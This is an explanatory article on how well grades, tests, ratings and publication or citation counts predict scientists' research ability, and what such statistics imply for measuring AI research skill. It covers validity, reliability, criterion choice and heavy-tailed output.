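# Predictors of research ability in scientists and their lessons for measuring AI

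## Research predictors and how their accuracy is expressed

A predictor of research ability is anything an evaluator can measure to forecast how well a person will do research. Universities use predictors to admit doctoral students, laboratories use them to hire, and funding agencies use them to award grants to scientists. For about a century, psychologists have checked how often such forecasts come true, mostly with statistics they first developed for schools and hiring.

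A doctoral admissions committee with a hundred applicants for ten places wants to choose the ten who will become the best researchers, but it won't know who they were for a decade or more. It has to choose using a file on each applicant. The file may include scores from a general ability test, which covers reasoning across many kinds of problems, or from an exam in the subject. It may also include a work sample, which is a representative piece of the real work, such as a critique of a flawed experiment. The applicant's past record includes grades, a thesis and perhaps a publication. Letters and interviews add other people's judgement. Some committees also try to gauge personality and motivation, such as whether an applicant will keep going after a year of failed experiments.

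People who measure AI systems now face a problem similar to the committee's. Current tests of AI on AI research mostly cover software engineering, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). Newer benchmarks try to score other parts of research separately. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on experimental judgement, and in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge pairs of research proposals. People have long tried to score the parts of research separately in human scientists, and the results are easy to misread without some statistics.

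### Predictors, criteria and correlations

Psychologists call the outcome they want to forecast the criterion. For the department, it might be the citations each student's papers collect within ten years, or a panel's rating of the work. Allred, in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, points out that validating a test first requires a performance measure, and presumes that a suitable one exists. That is a large presumption for research, because scientists disagree about what counts as success.

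Researchers compare a predictor with a criterion by expressing each as the number of standard deviations from its average. The standard deviation measures spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 68 per cent of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. On this scale, the correlation, written r, is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the criterion from the predictor. If r = 0.3, a person who scores one standard deviation above average on the predictor is expected to score 0.3 standard deviations above average on the criterion. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means that a straight line does not help predict the criterion. The correlation between a predictor and its criterion is called the validity coefficient.

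Allred made up several data sets to show what different coefficients look like. Each had 1,000 people with a test score and a performance score between 0 and 50, and anyone who performed above 25 counted as a success. With a coefficient of 0.96, everyone in the highest band of test scores succeeded and nobody in the 6-to-10 band did. With 0.52, the success rate was 79 per cent in the highest band and 14 per cent in the lowest. With 0.19, it was 67 per cent in the highest band and 41 per cent in the lowest.

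The 0.52 test would be very good by the standards of real selection. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compiled average validities for about two dozen ways of choosing employees. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, had the highest average, at 0.42. The middle 80 per cent of their estimated range ran from 0.18 to 0.66, so an employer who adopts one could get a rather weak predictor or a very strong one.

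A single coefficient can also hide the shape of a relationship. Two of Allred's data sets each had a coefficient of 0.65. In one, high scorers all performed well, while low scorers performed anywhere from badly to well. In the other, performance varied most among high scorers. A department that admits only top scorers would do well with the first test but would often be disappointed by the second.

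### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Predictors in this field usually have only a weak relationship with later performance. *Do grades and tests predict adult accomplishment?*, a review of studies on groups including scientists, physicians, managers and students, found generally low positive relationships between academic aptitude or grades and later accomplishment.

The share of the variance in the outcome that a predictor accounts for is a poor guide to how well the committee will pick its ten people. This share is the square of the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.3 gives 0.09, or nine per cent. Coefficients are commonly read this way, and such a low figure makes the predictor seem almost useless.

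The expected gain from selection is a better guide. Gempp (2026), in *Utility Analysis Methods for Personnel Selection*, calculates it by multiplying the validity coefficient by the average predictor score of the people selected, in standard deviations. On a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so a validity coefficient of 0.3 gives a gain of 0.53. If the department admits the ten applicants with the highest predictor scores, their average outcome should be about 0.53 standard deviations better than that of ten applicants chosen at random. An outcome that far above the pool's average is roughly the cutoff for the best 30 per cent of the pool.

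With perfect foresight, the gain would have been the full 1.755. A selector using a predictor with r = 0.3 therefore gets 30 per cent of the best possible gain, and in general r is the fraction of that gain the selector obtains.

The committee may care more about finding the very best candidates. If the predictor and the outcome are jointly normal with r = 0.3, about 22 per cent of people in the top tenth on the predictor are also in the top tenth on the outcome, against 10 per cent by chance. With a hundred candidates and ten places, the committee would admit about two of the ten who later do best, while a lottery would admit one on average.

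The arithmetic for other correlations, always with the top tenth selected, looks like this:

| Correlation | Gain in average outcome (standard deviations) | Share of those chosen who reach the top tenth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 47% |

Even at 0.7, which hardly any predictor of human performance reaches, more than half of those chosen miss the top tenth.

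The gain also depends on how selective the department can be. One that has to take half of its applicants gains only 0.24 standard deviations from the same r = 0.3 predictor, because the top half of a pool is not far above its average. The benefit accumulates over many decisions and is barely noticeable in any one of them. Among applicants with identical predictor scores, the standard deviation of outcomes is still about 95 per cent of that in the whole pool (the square root of 1 − 0.09). A committee can therefore reasonably use such a predictor to rank a hundred applicants, but it would be foolish to rely on it to tell one student that she will never become a scientist.

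All of this assumes a bell curve. Scientific output is much more skewed, so the table gives only rough sizes and would need recalculating for a criterion such as citation counts.

### Entering science and doing well in it

Predicting whether a fifteen-year-old will become a scientist is different from predicting which scientists will do the best work. The first prediction has a yes-or-no outcome and compares the fifteen-year-old with everyone else of the same age. The second compares researchers with one another.

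A characteristic can predict who becomes a scientist but be useless for predicting which scientists do good research. If nearly everyone who becomes a physicist loved mathematics at fifteen, and few other people did, love of mathematics would predict entry into physics very well. It would not predict success among working physicists, because nearly all of them had it. Conversely, skill at choosing research problems might have little effect on who enrols in a doctoral programme, where the supervisor often supplies the problem, but a large effect on how well researchers do ten years later.

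The two forecasts are easiest to confuse in follow-up studies. Suppose researchers trace a class of doctoral students fifteen years later, count everyone's papers, and enter a zero for those who left science. Their criterion now measures both staying in science and doing well there. A student's wish for an academic career could correlate well with this count and have no bearing on the quality of anyone's work. Reviews that pool many outcomes have a similar problem. *Do grades and tests predict adult accomplishment?* included studies of income and occupational attainment along with studies of creative scientists, so its general finding of low positive relationships does not show how well grades separate good researchers from mediocre ones. The department can make more use of its specific finding that the relationship was stronger the closer a test's content came to the demands of a field.

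The department's applicants have all decided to try research already, so it mostly needs to predict how well they will perform. A predictor known for forecasting who enters science may not predict that.

### What a second predictor adds

Committees usually consider more than one measure of an applicant, such as grades and a test score. The test's incremental validity is how much the score improves a forecast already based on the grades. It can be far smaller than the test's own validity coefficient.

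A second predictor adds less when it overlaps with the first. Suppose two predictors each correlate 0.3 with the outcome. If they are uncorrelated with each other, the best combination of the two correlates 0.42 with the outcome. If they correlate 0.8 with each other, as two tests of much the same skill might, the best combination correlates 0.32. The second test then adds only 0.02, even though a study of that test alone would report a correlation of 0.3.

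Sackett and colleagues combined six predictors used in hiring, including a cognitive ability test, a structured interview and an integrity questionnaire. By their revised estimates, cognitive ability alone has a validity of 0.31, and giving it zero weight in the combination lowered the overall validity from 0.61 to 0.56. With older, higher estimates of the individual validities, the same step had lowered it from 0.66 to 0.46. The ability test therefore looked nearly redundant under the revised estimates but indispensable under the older ones.

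A high correlation between a new test of research skill and later success is less impressive if the test mostly repeats information already available from grades.

### How measurement error lowers a correlation

A student who takes the same kind of exam twice gets two different marks, and two professors who read the same thesis disagree about it. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, set out the standard way of handling this. A person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions, and error is the difference between a particular score and that average. Reliability is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. It runs from 0, where scores are all error, to 1, where they have none. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring the same thing twice and correlating the results.

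Baseball batting averages have low reliability from year to year, about 0.38 according to Revelle and Condon. A player who bats .343 in a league that averages .260 should expect to bat about .291 the next year, even with no change in skill, because part of the high average was luck. Similarly, the ten applicants with the highest test scores have usually had some luck.

Error also weakens correlations, and the mechanism is simple. Random errors in the predictor have nothing to do with random errors in the criterion, so they leave the extent to which the two measures vary together unchanged. But they do widen the spread of each measure. A correlation is the shared variation divided by the two spreads, so it has to fall. The attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, gives the size of the drop:

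$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of predictor} \times \text{reliability of criterion}}$$

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) pooled earlier studies and found an average agreement of 0.52 between supervisors who rated the same person's overall performance. When a supervisor's rating is the measure of performance, this unreliability is expected to shrink a predictor's correlation to 0.72 (the square root of 0.52) times its true value. If a skill's true correlation with job performance is 0.5, a study that tests the skill perfectly would therefore report about 0.36. Even a perfect predictor would be expected to show a correlation of only 0.72.

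Error in the criterion makes a predictor look worse than it is, but the department would still choose better researchers by using it. Error in the predictor makes the choices themselves worse, because the committee has to rely on the noisy score. If the test in the example has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation drops to 0.32. Correcting for the noisy ratings alone brings it back to 0.45, which is the relevant figure for someone who has to use the test as it stands. Sackett and colleagues call a coefficient corrected in this way the operational validity. Where there are grounds for it, they also correct for range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation in a group that has already been through selection.

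The accuracy of a correction depends on the reliability estimate it uses. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) estimated reliability at 0.65 across 132 independent samples, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees. It advises against using one overall figure for all jobs. With a reliability of 0.65 instead of the earlier 0.52, an observed correlation of 0.36 corrects to 0.45 instead of 0.50.

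*Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* raises a deeper objection. It argues that systematic differences between raters are not random error, although the formula treats them as such. Two professors may disagree about a student because one saw her design experiments and the other saw her write. If so, the correction removes some information about her as noise, and the corrected validity comes out too high. Collecting more ratings alone would not settle the matter, because the dispute is over how to interpret disagreement between raters.

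## Deciding what counts as research success

Nobody can observe the success a committee cares about in time to use it, so researchers judge every forecast against a stand-in, such as supervisors' ratings. A poor stand-in can make a good predictor look useless or a useless one look good. Psychologists call this the criterion problem. Removing every random error from the ratings would not solve it. Supervisors might agree perfectly about which students are diligent and pleasant to work with, and the department would then learn only which applicants become that kind of student.

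### Ultimate and intermediate criteria

Hartnett and Willingham (1979), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed how American universities judge graduate students and interviewed deans and faculty at ten of them. They start from the psychologist Robert Thorndike's 1949 distinction between immediate, intermediate and ultimate criteria. Immediate criteria, such as course grades, are available within months. Intermediate criteria come later, and for a future scientist they include independent projects, innovative work and early publications. The ultimate criterion is success over a whole career.

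Hartnett and Willingham think it neither practical nor reasonable to validate an admissions test against career success. Success depends on personal factors that have little to do with what graduate schools teach, people define it in many ways, and good measures of it are hard to obtain. This is a fair defence of an exam meant to predict how students will do on a course, but it is less help to a laboratory or funder that wants discoveries. Laboratories and funders use intermediate criteria because they can't wait for the ultimate one, and they need to know how far the two differ.

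*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), defines criterion contamination as including extraneous elements in a measure of success, and criterion deficiency as omitting pertinent ones. If a physicist has thousands of citations from papers with two thousand authors each, her citation count is contaminated, because much of it reflects membership of a large team. It is also deficient if she wrote software that her whole field relies on but nobody cites. SIOP also lists unequal scale units as a fault. For example, a first paper is a bigger step than a 61st, but each adds one to a count of papers.

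Contamination can change which predictor looks best. Hartnett and Willingham retell a case from the Second World War in which tests of verbal ability and reading comprehension best predicted grades at a school for naval gunner's mates. The instructors had based the grades on multiple-choice questions about lectures and manuals. Once the school had students adjust and repair actual guns, the reading tests stopped predicting who did well.

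Random error in a criterion tends to shrink a predictor's correlation with it, but contamination can raise or lower the correlation. At the gunnery school, contamination raised the reading tests' correlation with grades, because the grades partly reflected reading ability, which they were not meant to measure. Correcting the grades for unreliability would have inflated the correlation further.

### What the usual criteria measure

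Graduate students regard finishing the doctorate as the most important outcome. It is some evidence of research ability, since hardly anyone completes a dissertation without persistence and some competence at research. But it does not distinguish an adequate thesis from a brilliant one, and an evaluator has to wait eight to ten years for it. Universities record degrees accurately but failures much less so, because many students drift away without formally deciding to leave. Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations*, add that some programmes give departing doctoral students a master's degree, which a careless study could count as a success.

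Among the studies that Hartnett and Willingham collected, one found that about 38 per cent of students had dropped out after ten years, and another found that over 50 per cent had dropped out after eight. Students often left because of money, illness, family or a bad relationship with an adviser. A 1970 report estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of men in physical science or psychology at small, distinguished graduate schools finished, compared with 5 to 15 per cent of women in the humanities and arts at large, less distinguished universities. Differences in research ability can hardly explain a gap that wide.

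Judging the quality of the thesis would only partly help. According to a 1960 account that Hartnett and Willingham cite, doctoral students in the humanities and sciences chose their own topics less than 10 per cent of the time. An excellent thesis may therefore reflect the supervisor's skill at choosing problems.

Publication counts measure output, interest in research, and the stamina to get papers through review, but not quality. The counts are fairly dependable. Schrader (1978), in *Admissions Test Scores as Predictors of Career Achievement in Psychology*, studied 215 psychologists about ten years after their doctorates and found that total papers and first-author papers correlated at about 0.9. It hardly mattered which he used, though it could matter more in a field with longer author lists. Ten years is a long wait, but earlier counts are less informative. Faculty told Hartnett and Willingham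 that the typical graduate student had published nothing. Some of those who had published were made co-authors by a generous professor, while equally able students did similar work and got no credit.

Citation counts measure quality better than publication counts do because they show that other researchers noticed the work, although some citations are criticisms. They miss good work that few people have read. Citations also take longer to arrive than publications, since other people have to read the paper and then publish their own. They are also hard to count accurately. The citation index that Schrader used gave authors' initials only, so he had to check doubtful cases against abstracts and original articles to avoid crediting one psychologist with another's citations. Totals still differ between modern databases. For one set of 4,000 scientists, Scopus recorded 102 million citations and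 Google Scholar recorded 221 million.

Those totals come from *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021). The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 to combine output and citations in one number. A scientist has an h-index of 30 if 30 of her papers have at least 30 citations each. A single highly cited paper barely raises it, and neither does a long list of uncited papers. But a scientist whose only three papers transformed a field and have 10,000 citations each has an h-index of 3. The index also accumulates over a career, so it favours older scientists and is little use for judging people who have just started.

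Koltun and Hafner tested how well the h-index tracks reputation. They ranked the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics by h-index and by major awards, such as Nobel Prizes and academy memberships. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of researchers ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. In the Scopus data for physics, tau fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. The average over all four fields and both databases fell less steeply, from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

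Longer author lists are the most likely cause of the decline. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, and the h-index gives every author full credit. When Koltun and Hafner divided each paper's citations among its authors before computing the index, the decline disappeared, with an average tau of 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. Tau for the ordinary h-index still declined after they removed everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors, so giant collaborations are not the whole explanation.

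This is strong evidence against using the h-index to rank the most cited people in a field. It is weaker evidence against using it in an ordinary department, where researchers' citation counts differ far more and the index may work better. The comparison also depends on awards being a better measure of reputation than the h-index.

Ratings by supervisors can cover things that no count includes, such as whether a researcher talks colleagues out of bad experiments. They are also quick, since a supervisor can rate someone after a year. Their weakness is reliability. Kuncel and colleagues found no good reliability estimate for faculty ratings of students, so they used 0.52, the estimate for ratings by supervisors in ordinary jobs. Many professors barely know students other than their own, according to Hartnett and Willingham. A general impression of a student also tends to colour every specific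 rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. When researchers built separate scales for qualities such as independence and critical ability in graduate students, the scales correlated highly with one another and had minimal reliability.

Fellow students often see more of each other's daily work than a professor does. Hartnett and Willingham found few studies of peer ratings, but the results were encouraging. In one study of trainee clinical psychologists, peers predicted the trainees' later success almost as well as trained psychologists did. But those studies used peer ratings to predict other outcomes, and it remained unclear how reliable the ratings would be as a measure of success themselves.

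Prizes reflect a field's judgement of its best work, often decades after the work appeared. They are nearly useless for telling average researchers from poor ones, since even among Koltun and Hafner's highly cited scientists, 75.6 per cent had none of the awards on the list. The reliability of a prize is hard to estimate because no second committee repeats the selection independently. Rarity also limits how strongly a predictor can correlate with winning. If 13 per cent of a group hold an honour, a normally distributed predictor that perfectly separated holders from everyone else would correlate only about 0.63 with holding it.

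### How closely the criteria agree

If these criteria all measured one quality, they should agree closely apart from random error. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1966 study by Creager that found a correlation of only 0.30 between citations and research productivity. *Prediction of creativity in a sample of research scientists* (Mullins, 1963) found no significant relationship between supervisors' ratings and publication counts for 131 physical scientists. In a sample of that size, a correlation below about 0.17 would not be statistically significant, so a weak relationship could still exist.

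Schrader's criteria agreed better. Among the 150 psychologists for whom he had graduate admissions scores, citations and publications correlated at 0.64, and each correlated at about 0.4 with election as a fellow of the American Psychological Association. Even so, social and personality psychologists averaged more citations than the group that included experimental and physiological psychologists (56 against 36), but fewer papers (9 against 13). A department that hired by either count would therefore lean towards one branch of psychology without intending to.

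In 1961, Taylor, Smith, Ghiselin and Ellison set out to measure many kinds of contribution in one sample of Air Force scientists. When one study uses citations and another uses ratings, their results may differ because of the criteria or because of the people. Taking every measure on the same scientists rules out the second explanation.

A recent survey asked what scientists themselves mean by success. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Success in Science*, had more than 10,000 scientists in Poland rate ten elements of academic success on a five-point scale. They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, and found four groups:

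- institutional prestige and recognition, such as academy memberships and keynote talks
- international publication, mainly in top journals
- national awards and research funding
- formal promotion

The four dimensions correlated with one another at about 0.30 to 0.45. Publishing in top international journals had the strongest links to the other elements, while publishing in top national journals was peripheral. Respondents who collaborated more internationally tended to rate the international elements higher, and older respondents gave more weight to professorships and academy membership.

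These are correlations between opinions about success, so they do not show how often the same people achieve all four kinds. International journals may be central partly because Kwiek and Roszka invited only scientists with work in Scopus, and about a fifth of them responded. Still, a committee that uses a single criterion would leave out much of what these scientists count as success.

### How the criterion changes the best predictor

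The following example uses five invented scientists, ten years after their doctorates. Brandt belongs to a very large collaboration. Dahl has written few papers, but one opened a new line of research. The peer rating is a panel's score out of ten for the importance of each scientist's work. The last two columns show possible predictors from their student days: the number of papers published before the doctorate, and a mark out of 100 for a critique of a flawed experiment.

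| Scientist | Papers | Citations | Peer rating | Student papers | Critique mark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abara | 60 | 900 | 7 | 6 | 70 |
| Brandt | 45 | 4,000 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Castro | 30 | 600 | 6 | 4 | 80 |
| Dahl | 15 | 2,000 | 9 | 1 | 90 |
| Egan | 10 | 150 | 4 | 2 | 50 |

Abara ranks first by papers, Brandt by citations and Dahl by peer rating. The three rankings are somewhat similar, and Egan is last in all of them. The rank correlations are 0.5 between papers and citations, 0.4 between citations and ratings, and 0.3 between papers and ratings, all in the range that real studies report.

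The number of student papers has a rank correlation of 0.9 with later papers, 0.2 with citations and −0.1 with the peer rating. The critique mark's correlations are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. A researcher who validated both predictors against publication counts would tell the department to admit students who had already published and to drop the critique. A researcher who used the peer rating would tell it to select on the critique and ignore student papers, and one who used citations would find both predictors weak.

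Five people are too few to validate anything, but real samples show similar swings. In Schrader's sample, scores on a subject exam taken before graduate school correlated at 0.41 with citations, 0.32 with publications and 0.04 with fellow status. Only 13 per cent of the sample were fellows, which limits the correlation to about 0.63, so rarity can't explain a figure so close to zero. Anyone using fellowship as the only criterion would have concluded that early knowledge of the subject was irrelevant to a career in psychology. Mullins examined 42 test scores and found that four were significantly related to supervisors' ratings and seven to publications. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results for each criterion, so some of those tests may have predicted neither.

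### Using several criteria

Combining several imperfect criteria measures research success better than using one, because some of their errors cancel. For example, a large team may inflate a researcher's citations without raising their peer ratings, so averaging the two dilutes the advantage. Suppose three criteria each correlate 0.5 with true research success and are otherwise unrelated, so that they correlate 0.25 with one another. Their average correlates 0.71 with true success.

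Averaging helps less if the criteria share a bias. If the same three criteria correlate 0.6 with one another because they all favour people in famous laboratories, their average correlates only 0.58 with success. Adding the h-index to a citation count and a publication count therefore helps little, because it mostly repeats the information in those two counts.

Some evidence suggests that combining measures of success works in practice. *How Well Do Bibliometric Indicators Correlate With Scientific Eminence* reanalysed data on eminent psychologists that an earlier article had interpreted as showing only small to moderate links between reputation, output and citations. The earlier article relied on partial regression coefficients, which show only what each measure adds to the others and so understate how much overlapping measures explain together. In the reanalysis, a single index built from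 the publication and citation measures had a coefficient of 0.70 with reputation and accounted for 46 per cent of its variance. Part of this link may be circular, because psychologists probably form their opinions of colleagues partly from publication lists.

Averaging criteria that measure different kinds of success can hide a useful predictor. Suppose a predictor correlates 0.4 with one of the three criteria in the first example and zero with the other two. It correlates only 0.19 with their average, so a department that looked only at the average might discard it. If the department badly needs people who do well on that one criterion, it should keep the criteria separate and report a validity coefficient for each.

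Hartnett and Willingham thought universities' overall judgement of graduate students was probably reasonably accurate, because over several years the strengths of one criterion make up for the shortcomings of another. They based this on reading and interviews, and had no data to test it. But a department that wants to validate its own predictors should choose its criteria and their weights before it looks at any correlations, because with half a dozen criteria available, almost any predictor will look good against one of them.

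## Allowing for very unequal output among scientists

A small share of scientists will account for much of the total, whichever count a department chooses as its criterion. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) reports that the most productive tenth of scientists in Poland write about half of all papers, and the top hundredth write about a tenth. These shares hardly changed over three decades, and the top tenth also produce about half of the papers across 11 European countries. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. By contrast, the tallest tenth of adults make up only about 11 per cent of everyone's combined height.

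### The shape of the distribution

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how often each author appeared in an index of chemistry papers and in a history of physics. He found a simple pattern, now called Lotka's law. If $a_1$ authors have one paper, the number with n papers is roughly

$$a_n = \frac{a_1}{n^2}$$

Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, adds that about 60 per cent of authors have only one paper. It follows that about 15 per cent have two, 7 per cent have three, and 6 per cent have ten or more.

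Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, found that Lotka left out every chemist with more than 30 papers when he fitted this curve, because there were too few of them to make it smooth. Those chemists had written 17 per cent of the papers, and one of them, the biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346. Lotka also credited each joint paper to its senior author alone, so some of the largest totals reflect the work of many people. His law describes ordinary authors fairly well but describes the most productive ones poorly.

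Among established researchers, a lognormal curve fits paper counts better than Lotka's. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues, 2026) studied 26,876 holders of a competitive Brazilian research fellowship and found that their paper counts were lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the counts followed a bell curve. The median was about 68 papers, and a researcher one standard deviation above it on the log scale had about 144. A lognormal curve has one more adjustable parameter than Lotka's, which gives it an advantage in any comparison. But the fit is also good in its own right, since about half of the samples simulated from the fitted curve deviated from it more than the real data did.

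The fellows were a selected group with at least ten papers each, whereas most of Lotka's chemists had one. *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* (2009) found that output per author in six journals combined the two shapes. It was roughly lognormal up to a cutoff and had a heavier tail above it.

### Multiplied skills or accumulated advantage

In 1957, the physicist William Shockley offered an explanation for the lognormal distribution of publication and patent counts he had found at Bell Laboratories and other research organisations. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post about his article, lists the eight things he thought a researcher must do to produce a paper: find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper,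 and persist with the changes a journal requests. Failure at any one of these prevents publication, so Shockley multiplied the factors. A researcher who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5 to the eighth power).

Multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so the product is roughly lognormal. The differences in each skill can be modest. If the factors are independent and vary equally, a person one standard deviation above the median on a single factor needs to be only about 42 per cent better at it for total log output to have a standard deviation of 1.

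In Shockley's model, a perfect test of one of the eight factors would correlate only 0.35 with log output (one divided by the square root of 8). The skill could still be essential, since someone with no ability to recognise a worthwhile result would publish nothing. But collaborators can make up for some weaknesses, as when a poor writer works with a good one.

The rival explanation, which sociologists call cumulative advantage, doesn't require any differences in skill. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert Merton, describes how recognition and resources flow to scientists who already have them. A well-known scientist gets more credit for the same work. That credit brings grants, students and collaborators, which lead to more papers.

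de Solla Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, worked out how unequal the results could be. Take 1,000 urns, each holding one red ball and one black ball, and draw from them one at a time. A red ball is a success, and it goes back into its urn with a second red ball, which makes the next success more likely. The first black ball ends that urn's turn. Half of the urns fail at the first draw, a third of the remainder fail at the second, and a quarter of those still left fail at the third. The expected number with exactly n successes is 1,000/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is close to Lotka's inverse square when n is large. About 500 urns have no successes and about ten have 100 or more, although all of them started out identical.

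Both processes can produce a heavy tail, so the shape of the distribution doesn't show which one is at work. Changes over a career are more informative, because if advantage accumulates, scientists who started at the same time should become more unequal in output as they age. Frota and colleagues looked for this pattern with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of papers and approaches 1 when one person has them all. The index was about 0.4 and rose by 0.019 for each additional decade since the doctorate. Cumulative advantage would produce such a rise, but thirty years would add only about 0.06, so most of the inequality was already present among the younger fellows. The study also compared different people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, and all of them had done well enough to win the fellowship.

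Kwiek and Roszka note that cumulative advantage cannot explain differences among the youngest scientists, who have had little time to accumulate advantages. Some sociologists therefore believe that a few scientists are superb from the start, an idea known as the "sacred spark".

Successful scientists also tend to publish faster as their careers go on. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (Petersen, Riccaboni and colleagues, 2012) found that the total output of 200 highly cited physicists grew roughly as career length to the power 1.3, so a career twice as long produced about 2.5 times as many papers. For 100 assistant professors, the exponent was 1.15. Cumulative advantage would cause such acceleration, but so would getting better at research. In the paper's simulation, equally capable scientists compete for opportunities to publish, and those with better records get more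 of them. When only the recent record counts, as it might under short contracts, one unlucky period can end a career.

If Shockley was right, an admissions committee should expect a good test of research skill to predict output, at least modestly. If differences in output come only from cumulative advantage, no test of skill could predict them, though early papers would still predict later ones because early success makes later success more likely. Both explanations are probably partly right, with cumulative advantage magnifying differences in skill that are real but smaller than the differences in output.

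### What a heavy tail does to a correlation

Suppose that log output is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The top tenth of scientists then produce about 39 per cent of all papers. If a normally distributed predictor correlates 0.40 with log output, its correlation with the raw number of papers is only 0.31. The predictor is no worse, but the straight line behind a correlation fits badly when a few people have enormous totals. With s as the standard deviation of log output, the conversion is

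$$r_{\text{raw}} = r_{\text{log}} \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{e^{s^2}-1}}$$

The loss grows quickly as output becomes more unequal. The first row of the table below uses the spread in output among the Brazilian fellows. The last row uses the spread at which the top tenth of scientists would produce half of all papers, as in Poland.

| Standard deviation of log output | Share produced by the top tenth | Raw correlation when the log correlation is 0.40 | Raw correlation when the log correlation is 1 |
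|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 39% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 1.28 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Two studies of the same predictor could therefore report coefficients of 0.40 and 0.25 because one took logarithms and the other did not. Raw counts also make the results of small studies unstable. In a sample of 100 scientists with a log standard deviation of 1, the most productive person would typically have about 7 per cent of all the papers, and that person's test score alone can move the coefficient noticeably. Using logarithms or ranks avoids this. Zero has no logarithm, so analysts usually add one to every count to include researchers with no papers.

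Unequal output also changes how much a committee gains from selection. The committee from the first section admits ten applicants out of a hundred using a predictor that correlates 0.3 with the outcome, here log output. If log output has a standard deviation of 1, those ten should publish about 63 per cent more than ten applicants chosen at random. With perfect foresight, the committee would have chosen ten people who publish 3.9 times the average. It therefore gets 22 per cent of the best possible gain, compared with 30 per cent if output followed a bell curve, but 63 per cent more papers is still a large gain from a weak predictor. The chance that someone it admits ends up in the top tenth is still 22 per cent, because taking logarithms does not change anyone's rank.

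### Do prolific scientists do better work?

A department that wants important discoveries may not care about the number of papers as such. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that the two are closely linked. Under his equal-odds rule, a scientist's number of high-impact works, or hits, rises in proportion to the total number of works:

$$H = \rho T + u$$

H is the number of hits, T is the total number of works, ρ is the average hit rate, and u is how far an individual departs from the average. Under this rule, the hit rate, H/T, is not correlated with T. Prolific scientists have more hits because they make more attempts, and their attempts are on average no better or worse than anyone else's.

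If 2 per cent of papers are hits and each paper is an independent attempt, the chance of at least one hit in T papers is 1 − 0.98^T. A scientist with 20 papers has a 33 per cent chance of at least one hit and should expect 0.4 hits, while a scientist with 200 papers has a 98 per cent chance and should expect four.

A small sample of papers is weak evidence of a scientist's hit rate. A scientist whose true rate is 4 per cent, twice the average, still has a 44 per cent chance of having no hits in 20 papers.

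The equal-odds rule allows some scientists to have higher hit rates than others, as long as those scientists are not systematically more or less prolific. A stricter version gives everyone the same rate. Even then, luck would scatter scientists around the expected number of hits. A scientist with 200 papers and a 2 per cent hit rate would be expected to have four hits, with a standard deviation of about two. In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues (2020) used this scatter as a test. If the rule holds and the scatter is wider than luck alone would produce, hit rates differ between people. If the scatter is significantly narrower, that is strong evidence against even the looser rule. They applied the test to published data on idea generation and scientific output, and concluded that equal odds is a useful baseline.

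Much larger data sets also support the looser rule fairly well. They cover about 1.5 million inventors with US patents, 1,742 psychologists in German-speaking countries and 20,296 scientists from many fields. Total citations rose with the number of works in all three, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.77. The correlation between the number of works and average citations per work was 0.04 for the inventors, 0.07 for the scientists and practically zero for the psychologists.

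The data also fit a further prediction, called the tilted funnel. Scientists with few papers cannot have many hits, but those with many papers may have many hits or hardly any, so a plot of hits against papers should fan out to the right. Among the psychologists, an increase of one standard deviation in output was associated with an increase in citations of only 0.12 standard deviations at the tenth percentile of citations, but 1.49 at the ninetieth.

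The rule did not fit the data exactly. The variance around the line was 17 per cent smaller than predicted among inventors and 13 per cent smaller among the multi-field scientists, and the more prolific people in both groups had slightly more citations per work. Even trivial departures are statistically significant in samples this large, and the rule was never expected to hold exactly.

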